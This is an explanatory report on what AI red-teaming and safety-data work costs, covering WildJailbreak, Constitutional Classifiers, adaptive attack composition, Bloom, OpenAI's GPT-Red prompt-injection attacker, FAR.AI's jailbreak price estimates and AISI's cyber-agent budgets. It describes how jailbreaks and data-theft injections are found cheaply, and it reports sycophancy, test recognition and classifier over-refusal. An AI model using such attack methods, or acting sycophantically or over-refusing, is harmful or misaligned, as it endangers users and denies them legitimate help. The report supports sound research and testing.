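When the aim is to compare models, the choice of auditor may matter more than the choice of judge. Gautam and colleagues, who developed SimpleAudit, varied the target, auditor and judge models and measured how strongly the scores depended on each. They used partial η², which runs from 0 to 1 and excludes variation due to the other factors, so the values need not add up to 1. With local models only, it was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, and the auditor and judge values were too close to rank. When they added GPT‑5 as an auditor and judge, the values were 0.46 for the target, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 for the judge.

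Simula and SimulaMet's *SimpleAudit* page claims that the judge's effect "largely cancels" when models are compared. A judge that scores every model ten points too low leaves the gap between two models unchanged, whereas a harsher auditor can change it. The paper did not measure how much of the judge's effect cancels, and the argument fails if the judge is harsher on one model than on another, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. All of these figures come from the tool's developers and from eight Norwegian scenarios.

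Even if the offsets cancel, a judge can be too weak to use. Of the failures that GPT‑5 rated severe, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or harmless. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT‑5 did so for 4% when it graded again. These rates are measured against GPT‑5's verdicts, so they don't show how often any of the judges would agree with people.

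### The hours that flags take

Someone still has to read the flagged transcripts. At 500 tokens a turn, a five-turn transcript has about 1,900 words and a 30-turn transcript about 11,000. The table assumes that a reviewer reads 250 words a minute and needs no extra time to decide. As in the earlier example, the model fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

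| Attempts | Flagged transcripts | Hours at 5 turns | Hours at 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 109 | 14 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 1,089 | 136 | 817 |
| 1 million | 10,890 | 1,361 | 8,168 |

Reviewing the largest campaign would take one full-time person about eight months with five-turn transcripts and four years with 30-turn ones. Having a second person check a fifth of the flags, as FAR.AI did with its labels, would add 20% to that time. Petri's judge cites the messages behind each score, so a reviewer can start with those and read the rest only if the case is unclear.

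Reducing false positives saves far more time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 10,000 attempts would produce 19 flags instead of 109. Sending the 109 flags to a second judge would cost less than $2 at the earlier price, while reading them all takes 14 hours, so the second judge would be worth paying for even if it reduced false positives only modestly.

Some flagged replies also need a reviewer with specialist knowledge. FAR.AI's labellers were experienced red teamers but not experts in chemistry or biology. They checked whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether its instructions would work.

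## What it takes to generate a safety dataset

A project that builds a safety dataset pays for every item it generates but keeps only some of them, so its costs depend heavily on the share it keeps. In a test, by contrast, every graded transcript gives a result, even a refusal.

### From categories to a dataset

Suppose the shop wants several thousand examples to train its assistant to protect the staff code. Its developers first specify categories of prompts, such as those from customers who claim to be staff and those from customers who ask for the code in another language. This step takes few model calls, but any category the developers leave out will probably be missing from the dataset. Each candidate prompt then takes the same three calls as a round of testing, except that a generating model replaces the attacker.

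The next step is to remove near-duplicates. A small model converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the software drops one of any two prompts whose embeddings are too close. This takes very little computation. Comparing every pair among 262,000 prompts, with 768 numbers each, takes about 53 TFLOP, less than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process two transcripts of 2,000 tokens. Duplicates are expensive mainly because the project may already have paid for their replies and verdicts, so removing them before sending the prompts to the target saves money.

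If every training example that mentions a discount ends in a refusal, the assistant may learn to refuse all questions about discounts. The developers therefore add similar but harmless requests, such as a customer asking about the student discount, and pair them with helpful answers. Finally, people read a sample of the dataset to check that the labels are right.

### The cost of an accepted item

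These steps give a simple formula:

cost per accepted item = (generation + reply + grading) / yield + share checked by people × cost of a check

As an illustration, suppose the three calls cost $0.006 together, 10% of candidates survive, and people check 5% of the accepted items at $2 each. The calls cost $0.06 per accepted item and the checks $0.10, for a total of $0.16. Human work makes up more than 60% of the cost even though people read only one item in 20. (At the Opus 4.7 prices used earlier, $0.006 pays for about 700 tokens of reading and 100 of writing, so longer texts would need a cheaper model.)

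| Illustrative case | Calls | Human checks | Total per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.06 | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Calls at half the price | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| Yield of 2% | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| People check 1% of items | $0.06 | $0.02 | $0.08 |

Checking a fixed percentage of labels can waste money on a large dataset, because the precision of the check depends almost entirely on the number of items read. If about 5% of labels are wrong, 456 checks will measure the error rate to within two percentage points, whether the dataset has 20,000 items or 200,000. For 200,000 items, those checks would cost $912, compared with $20,000 for checking 5% of the items. Checking 5% makes sense if the developers want a separate error rate for each of 20 categories, which would take 9,120 checks.

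The formula also assumes that every candidate goes through all three calls. If each call costs $0.002 and a cheap filter removes half the candidates before they reach the target, the calls for each accepted item cost $0.04 instead of $0.06, provided the filter removes only candidates that would have been rejected anyway.

### WildJailbreak, a dataset from 2024

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) used such filters to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with replies. Its models are now old, but the paper documents the process in unusual detail.

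WildTeaming began by collecting attack tactics from real users. The researchers selected 16,854 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, all of which had drawn harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for these and any new ones in the whole set. GPT-4 found 105,438 examples, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics.

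The dataset has four parts of roughly similar size.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Model that wrote the prompt | Source of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Direct harmless look-alike | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Answer by GPT-3.5 |
| Harmful request disguised with tactics | 82,728 | GPT-4 or Mixtral-8x7B, an open model | Refusal copied from the direct version |
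| Harmless request written like an attack | 78,706 | Same method | Answer by GPT-3.5 |

Copying the refusals avoided generating 82,728 replies, almost a third of the total. This was possible because the dataset was meant to teach models how to respond, and a refusal that fits a direct request usually fits the disguised version too. The attacks didn't have to succeed against any particular target, so the project avoided much of the cost of collecting and grading a target's replies. However, many items in a dataset built this way may be attacks that the model already resists.

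The two filters removed disguised requests that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. In a separate attack experiment on the small model Vicuna-7B, the filters reduced the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46. A dataset of this size would cost about $42,000 at the illustrative price of $0.16 an item, including $26,000 for human checks.

Almost half of that money would go on harmless prompts, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model needs them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. With harmful prompts only, the model refused 54% of harmless requests that were written like attacks. With all four parts, it refused 1.6%. The share of disguised attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 1.7%, a small increase given how many more harmless requests the model answered.

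They also varied the amount of safety data. Adding 2,000 safety items to 150,000 general examples greatly improved safety, but it took up to 60,000 to get satisfactory responses (refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones) more than 95% of the time. At $0.16 an item, 2,000 items cost $320 and 60,000 cost $9,600.

More safety data doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained complied with 59% of direct harmful requests from HarmBench when it was given no safety data, 66% when it was trained on a mixture of existing public safety datasets, and 3% when it was trained on WildJailbreak. They suspect that the older datasets did badly because two of them contain pairs of better and worse replies, and the better reply may still be a poor example to imitate.

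### Data for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic generates similar data to train classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A model writes requests in each category, then writes both harmful and harmless replies to them. Other steps turn each text into many by translating it, paraphrasing it or applying known attack techniques.

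The model writes each item to fit a category, so the item comes with a label and may not need a grading call. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried replacing these labels with scores from a trained classifier. The detector they were training performed about equally well with either.

The project still has to pay for quality checks. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on weak attacks may make a classifier worse, and they recommend confirming that each generated attack gets a harmful reply from a model without safeguards. This check adds the reply and grading calls back to the budget for this part of the data. The researchers note that they did not test all their advice in controlled experiments.

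The harmless categories took further work. Anthropic's first prototype, which prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless categories, added more variations of the data and adjusted the classifiers' thresholds. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, refusals fell to about 1.7%. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harmless data.

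How much data to generate depends on what it will train. Sharma and colleagues found that larger training sets made their classifiers, which are fine-tuned language models, substantially more robust. Cunningham and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a much simpler detector that reads the protected model's internal activations. They trained it on about a quarter of their dataset, and adding more data did not improve it. They still used human data to test it, in the form of around 7,000 exchanges written by red teamers whose work had never gone into training.

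### When the generator refuses

A safety-trained model may refuse to write the harmful half of a dataset. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Even this model sometimes refused or went off topic, so they used another model to filter its output. A refusal left in the data with the label "harmful" trains the classifier to block refusals.

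Projects outside the large developers usually can't get a helpful-only model. If an ordinary model refuses 20% of requests, the project needs 25% more requests to get the same number of candidates, though the cost rises by less than 25% because refusals are short. Uneven refusals are a bigger problem. If the model refuses 10% of requests about petty fraud and 90% of those about weapons, 1,000 requests in each category produce 900 candidates on fraud and 100 on weapons. The project would need nine times as many requests about weapons as about fraud to balance the dataset, and the few weapons requests that the model accepts may be the mildest. It therefore helps to record the yield for each category.

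A project that pays for API access to its generator model also has to follow the developer's usage policy, which may forbid bulk requests for harmful text or require permission for them. A refusal wastes one call, but a suspended account can stop the whole project, so the plan should allow time to get permission. Running an open model on the project's own machines avoids the risk of suspension, but the project then has to pay for hardware, the model's licence may also restrict its use, and the model may write worse attacks.

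### Why later calls find less

Even a willing generator repeats itself. Suppose it has *N* different ideas and picks one at random on each call. After *n* calls, the expected number of different ideas is about

*N* × (1 − e^(−*n*/*N*))

If a generator produces one of 1,000 equally likely ideas on each call, the first 1,000 calls find about 632 of them, the next 1,000 add about 233, and the third 1,000 add about 86. With each further thousand calls, a new idea therefore takes about 2.7 times as many calls to find. Real generators are more likely to produce some ideas than others, so they start repeating sooner but continue to produce an occasional rare idea for longer.

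The search for tactics in *WildTeaming at Scale* found some of the same tactics in both of its conversation collections. One collection contained 3,903 distinct tactics and the other 2,526, but together they contained only 5,688. The second collection therefore added 1,785 new tactics, 29% fewer than it contained. The overlap was this small partly because thousands of different people wrote the prompts.

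Attack methods that search for one success at a time can produce many near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues measured how many attempts it took to find up to five different successful attacks for the same behaviour, counting two attacks as different if the similarity of their embeddings was below 0.75. On the small model Mistral-7B, a first success took an average of 2.4 attempts with WildTeaming and 3.3 (38% more) with PAIR, an earlier method in which an attacker model revises its own prompts. Averaged over goals of one to five different attacks, WildTeaming needed 8.7 attempts and PAIR needed 14.2 (63% more). AutoDAN, which evolves attacks from human-written prompts, usually found one attack and almost never a second.

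### Learned against random combination

WildTeaming gets its variety by combining requests and tactics at random, so it doesn't learn from its successes. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested whether learning from successes would find more of them. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming, which make about 670 million pairs.

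On each trial, their program draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. A small neural network with about 2,200 adjustable values predicts how likely each pair is to succeed. The program adds random variation to these predictions, with more variation where the network is less certain, and chooses the pair with the highest result. The attacker model turns that pair into an attack, the target replies, and the network learns from the judge's verdict. The program can't reuse a successful pair, but it can combine the same request with another tactic. One setting controls how much the program explores, and the researchers compared an exploratory version and an aggressive version against random combination.

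The table gives the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B. The last two rows assume that each run took 11 hours, the middle of the reported range. They also assume that the learned versions used ten GPUs and random combination used nine, since it doesn't need a GPU for the network.

| | Random | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
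| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Different requests per 1,000 model calls | 29 | 44 | 35 |
| GPU-minutes per success | 6.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| GPU-minutes per different request | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The aggressive version appears to cost less than a quarter as much as random combination per successful attack, but only about 9% less per distinct request. The exploratory version found the most requests on all three targets that Zymet and colleagues tested, 25% to 53% more than random combination. The aggressive version is the better choice for a project that needs many tactics, since it succeeded with more than twice as many as either alternative. The numbers per 1,000 calls assume three calls per trial, but the attacker needed extra calls to rewrite attacks that drifted off topic, so the numbers are slightly too high.

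Random combination produced few duplicates because its 876 successes came from a pool of 50,500 requests. The formula above predicts 868 different requests among those successes, and the run produced 864.

Checking for duplicates only within batches can underestimate repetition across a run. In the aggressive run, any 300 consecutive successes, both early and late, contained about 235 different requests. Fifteen such batches would contain about 3,500 different requests if none recurred in a later batch, but the whole run contained only 1,052. About 70% of the requests that looked new within their batch had therefore appeared in an earlier one. The gap was smaller in the exploratory run, where the counts for the five full batches added up to 1,442 and the whole run contained 1,321 different requests.

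Giving the attacker more material also increases variety. With three tactics per attack instead of one, the aggressive version had fewer successes against Llama-3.3-70B (3,711 instead of 5,579) but used 2,725 different requests instead of 1,900. Successes clustered by subject even in the exploratory run, where mental health, fraud and medical misinformation accounted for 56% of the successful requests against Llama-3-70B, so a balanced dataset would need a limit for each category.

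Learning on a smaller target may reduce the compute needed. Training on Mistral-7B took 70 to 84 GPU-hours, compared with 100 to 120 for Llama-3-70B. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded on 25% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further learning, compared with 9% for random combination. All three targets were open models that are now old, and a classifier graded every attempt, so some successes are probably false positives.

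### Generating evaluation suites

A project can also generate a test set instead of training data. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom does this for one behaviour at a time, such as sycophancy towards a user with delusions. It works in four stages. First, a model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. In the second stage, a model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. In the third, an agent simulates the user and any tools in a conversation with the target model, called a rollout. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 10, and another model reviews the whole suite.

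Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models on four behaviours, with 100 rollouts per suite and three repetitions, for a total of 192 suites and 19,200 rollouts. If each rollout had five turns, the conversations and verdicts would take about 211,000 calls. At the Opus 4.7 prices in the earlier example, this would cost about $2,900, or $53,000 with 30 turns. The first two stages add little to the cost because they don't have to run at every turn. According to Anthropic, designing, refining and generating the four evaluations took only a few days.

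Discarding the transcripts in which the model behaves well would distort the failure rate, but some filtering is useful. Anthropic found that removing transcripts that were unrealistic, or in which the model seemed to recognise the test, improved the quality of the evaluation and increased how often the tested behaviour appeared. Two projects with different filters could therefore report different failure rates for the same model.

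Bloom reports the share of rollouts that score at least 7. If the measured share is 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 independent rollouts and about six with 300. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rounded to zero on two of the behaviours. Even if none of the 300 rollouts for a behaviour scored 7 or higher, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

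Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, so a developer can replace a suite that has leaked into a model's training data for the cost of another run. The new results are comparable with the old ones only if the settings stay the same. Anthropic found that conversation length and the number of example transcripts changed the measured rates, though the ranking of the four models in one of its studies stayed largely the same.

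Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to show a particular quirk. The test used at least 3,000 rollouts across ten quirks, and Bloom separated the two versions for nine of them. For the tenth, people read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model showed the quirk about as often as the instructed one.

To choose a judge, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, which became the judge. At the illustrative $2 per transcript, the hand scoring would cost $80, very little compared with the rollouts, and it was enough to rule out the weakest judges. With only 40 transcripts, though, the best judge's correlation of 0.86 is compatible with true values from about 0.75 to 0.93.

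## What developers and outside testers report spending

Most of the costs so far come from experiments that researchers kept small enough to repeat many times. Fewer public accounts cover large campaigns on current commercial models, but three since late 2025 include some measure of cost. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. The nonprofit FAR.AI searched four companies' models for attacks that work reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, tested how much more AI agents can do with larger budgets. All of them reported their own spending, in different units.

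### How OpenAI trained GPT‑Red

GPT‑Red started from the weights of GPT‑5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It learned through *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its targets train against each other. In each round, according to OpenAI's technical paper, software picks an everyday task, such as searching a mailbox, and one of several defender models to carry it out. The software gives GPT‑Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address, and one place to write, such as the body of a single email.

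GPT‑Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. Automatic checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT‑Red receives a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender receives one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. Training uses these rewards to adjust both models.

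Most of the defender's runs in a round can be on practice drafts. If GPT‑Red tries 20 drafts before submitting, the defender runs 21 times, and the software discards the first 20 runs once it has the final attack. Using several defenders adds to the expense, but OpenAI found that an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

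OpenAI saved some work by adapting tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. It stopped the defender partway through a task and let the attacker edit one document or tool result. A program could grade many of the simpler tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, without a judge model.

OpenAI says the total compute for GPT‑Red was "roughly similar" to that of the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training for its recent GPT‑5 models. It calls GPT‑Red the largest published safety training run of this kind. Neither the paper nor the July 2026 post announcing GPT‑Red gives the amount in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. It is also unclear whether the total includes the defenders' compute. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI credits "intensive automated red-teaming" with finding jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) that it used to strengthen GPT‑5.6's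 protections, but "intensive" doesn't indicate how much compute or money it spent.

The comparison also covers only the final attacker. OpenAI had spent the previous six months training weaker versions and using their attacks on its production models, beginning with GPT‑5.2 according to the paper and GPT‑5.3 according to OpenAI's post. The researchers told MIT Technology Review for its article *Meet GPT-Red* that they had been working on the model for more than a year. A full account of the cost would include staff time, the earlier attackers and the construction of the training tasks.

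A smaller experiment gives some idea of what the training compute achieved. OpenAI trained a small GPT‑5-series model against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary model given only instructions, the same model when it could also practise on the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. However, self-play requires training two models instead of one, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives the most robustness per dollar.

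### Revising an attack or starting again

A tester with 50 queries can send 50 separate attacks or use each reply to improve the next attack. OpenAI compared these approaches using an untrained attacker that tried to make a GPT‑5-series model break an instruction from its developer. Both approaches succeeded more often with more queries. At the same number of queries, revising attacks based on replies worked better, and its advantage grew as the number increased.

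OpenAI describes this as a comparison at equal compute, but it plots the results against the number of queries, and the same number of queries can use different numbers of tokens. An attacker that revises its attempts has to process the earlier ones again with each query, so 30 sequential queries use about 15 times as many input tokens as 30 separate attacks. Prompt caching reduces the difference in price but not in waiting time.

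Training improved results further. In scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, GPT‑Red succeeded more often than GPT‑5.5 when both used the practice tool the same number of times. GPT‑Red also tended to use the tool more, so it could cost more than GPT‑5.5 in a campaign with no query limit.

Even queries can be hard to count. In one example, the attacker wrote a short program that sent five versions of an attack to the defender five times each, for a total of 25 calls. The attacker only had to read a summary of the results, which kept its context short. A log that recorded this as one action by the attacker would greatly undercount the queries.

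In another test, OpenAI set the budget in tokens and gave GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Each attacker could choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT‑5.5 stalled while GPT‑Red kept finding new attacks. A tester looking only for easy failures would have gained little from using GPT‑Red, the trained attacker. The coding agent ran on GPT‑5.4 mini, a small model, so the test is weaker evidence of how many tokens it takes to break OpenAI's strongest models.

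### What the attacks did for GPT‑5.6

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 on attacks from GPT‑Red. It measured how often each attack in a set worked on a defender, then trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. Without these precautions, a model could score well by learning to recognise attacks from its training.

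The published results vary widely because the tests used different attacks.

| Test of GPT‑5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections in held-out settings (GPT‑5.6 Sol) | 0.05% |
| Attacks by people in the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT‑Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Some of GPT‑Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
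| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | From 11% to just under 50% |

The 23% figure comes from MIT Technology Review, which reports that more than 90% of the same attacks worked on the original GPT‑5. The highest rates come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. OpenAI warns that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep any model from scoring perfectly on some of the tests, so these rates may include some false failures.

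The result under 4% comes from a test in which GPT‑Red could practise on GPT‑5.6 and write new attacks for it. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, which no longer worked. OpenAI expects real attackers to succeed less often because its products have additional safeguards that the test left out. But the rate is an average over attempts, so an attacker who kept trying would break a larger share of the scenarios.

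OpenAI says GPT‑Red has had less practice with images, conversations over several turns, and requests for forbidden content. A low success rate in those areas would be weaker evidence that the target is robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next flagship model, similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

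OpenAI ran the tests itself, using its own attacker, GPT‑Red, against a target it had trained. It isn't releasing GPT‑Red, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked "very promising", but she was commenting on OpenAI's evidence and had not run her own test.

OpenAI can spread the compute used to train GPT‑Red over several models, but it plans to keep training stronger attackers as its models become harder to break. That compute is therefore better counted as the amount needed for one generation of attacker than as a permanent investment.

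### What FAR.AI spent to find a reliable attack

FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the team sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The prompts combined known attack techniques with harmful requests in five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination of techniques counts as a *universal jailbreak* if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

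Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 designed by an experienced red teamer. The costs below are for random search and use API prices from June and July 2026.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
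| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) | 0 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimate) | 0 |

The first two costs are averages, the amount spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI had to spend that much to measure the averages reliably, but an attacker could stop at the first success. On average, one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini.

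The technical report doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok or Gemini. The judge missed a third of the real failures in biology, which could partly explain this result. But both companies also blocked most biology requests before the model wrote anything, even when the requests contained no attack, so their protection in biology does seem stronger.

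Expert knowledge made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, 12 times the rate for random combinations. On Gemini, 46% were, 26 times the random rate. The expert had to spread the combinations evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to either model, so a more focused effort might have done better. The costs leave out the expert's time. The host's summary in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, gives the cost per jailbreak in API credits. Someone starting from nothing would have the extra cost of collecting the techniques and building the software to combine them.

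Random search was still a good guide to where the weaknesses were. Across the five domains on Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could use cheap random tests to choose which domains experts should test.

### How much a first success costs

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a combination works on at least half, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to 103 in total, and stops at the first combination that works on at least 75%. With 103 requests, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting a combination that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time.

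The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × redundancy

The redundancy factor adjusts for near-duplicates. Ten jailbreaks that use the same technique reveal less about a model's weaknesses than ten unrelated ones, because a small change to the technique could make all ten fail. The factor is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike.

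The table compares this attacker with one who skips the eight-request screen and fully tests every combination.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

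Screening reduces the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, and the researchers calculate that a smaller screen would reduce it further. For Gemini, the median cost across domains falls from $3,300 without a screen to $285 with three requests, then rises to $979 with 30 because the attacker spends too much on combinations that don't work.

The two ways of calculating cost can give different answers about which domain is weakest. According to the announcement, cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak found. In the estimates for a first success, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains, at $206. The first-success estimates include the cost of confirmation and discount near-duplicates, so they are more useful for estimating an attacker's bill. The average is more useful for a tester who wants a large collection of working attacks.

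### Putting a price on an attack nobody found

Timm and colleagues found no jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT‑5.6 Sol, so they couldn't divide the cost by the number of jailbreaks. They replace the zero with 3, following the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations produce no success, the 95% upper bound on the share that work is 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum average cost per jailbreak.

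Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 on average to find one. An individual attacker could spend less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak before spending that much. The estimate doesn't show whether a jailbreak exists. If none of the possible combinations works, an attacker using this toolkit won't find one, however much they spend.

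The $14,200 minimum is a rough estimate. The report gives the same figure for every model and domain without a success, although the models have different prices, and gives it both with and without the screen. By the report's formula, screening should reduce the figure about 13-fold when almost every combination fails, because the attacker would try eight requests instead of 103. If the $14,200 assumes full testing, the minimum for an attacker who screens would be closer to $1,100. That would be 19 times the $58 average for Grok, whereas FAR.AI reports a gap of over a hundredfold.

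The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues changed the size of the screen, the definition of "universal" and the other settings, Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two stayed at the upper limit.

These costs apply only to attacks that don't adapt to the target. FAR.AI excluded methods that revise an attack after each reply, which can work better on the strongest targets, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, and FAR.AI also held some attacks back. A determined attacker might therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT‑5.6 Sol for less than $14,200 using another method, or might spend far more without success.

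FAR.AI removed details of the working attacks from the public report, but governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. This gives outsiders more opportunity to check the work than they have with GPT‑Red. FAR.AI also sent the full version to the companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences.

### How much agents gain from larger budgets

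AISI and Irregular tested how well an agent can carry out cyberattack tasks, not how well its safeguards resist an attacker, so a success means that the agent completed its task. The study is relevant because it measured how a limited budget can distort a result, which can also happen in safety tests that use agents.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, evaluators usually stop an agent after a set number of tokens or turns because they assume a longer run would change little. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, on selected tasks from their private collections. They tested leading models released through November 2025. To keep the agents working that long, AISI used compaction, as Petri does for its auditor.

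The newer models gained more from the extra token budget than the older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have seemed beyond the models' abilities in a test that stopped at 10 million. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few hard tasks approaching $100. A $10 AISI run that used the full 50-million-token limit would cost 20 cents per million tokens, less than half of Opus 4.7's price for reading from the cache. Most runs therefore probably ended before the limit or used cheaper models, so multiplying $0.20 by a token count isn't a reliable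 way to estimate a budget.

A single run is affordable, but a good estimate of a success rate needs many runs. At an average of $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $10,000 per model. AISI warns that its samples, though large enough to show that bigger budgets help, were too small to measure success rates precisely.

### Why each improvement costs more

AISI found a roughly *logarithmic* relation between the token budget and the success rate. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

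success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(budget)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, getting from 30% to 50% would take about 650 million tokens per attempt, 13 times the largest budget in the study. The relation must eventually stop holding, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

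Irregular proposed deciding when to stop by measuring the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The table shows this figure for AISI's example, assuming that tokens cost 20 cents per million and that every attempt uses its full budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost of 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $30 | $10.80 |
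| 2 million | 5% | $40 | $8.00 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $60 | $7.40 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $200 | $11.40 |
| 50 million | 30% | $1,000 | $33.30 |

AISI and Irregular found that, on their difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the token budget grows. With a very small budget, the agent almost never finishes, so the tester pays mostly for failures. As the budget gets large, more tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong or to problems the agent can't solve.

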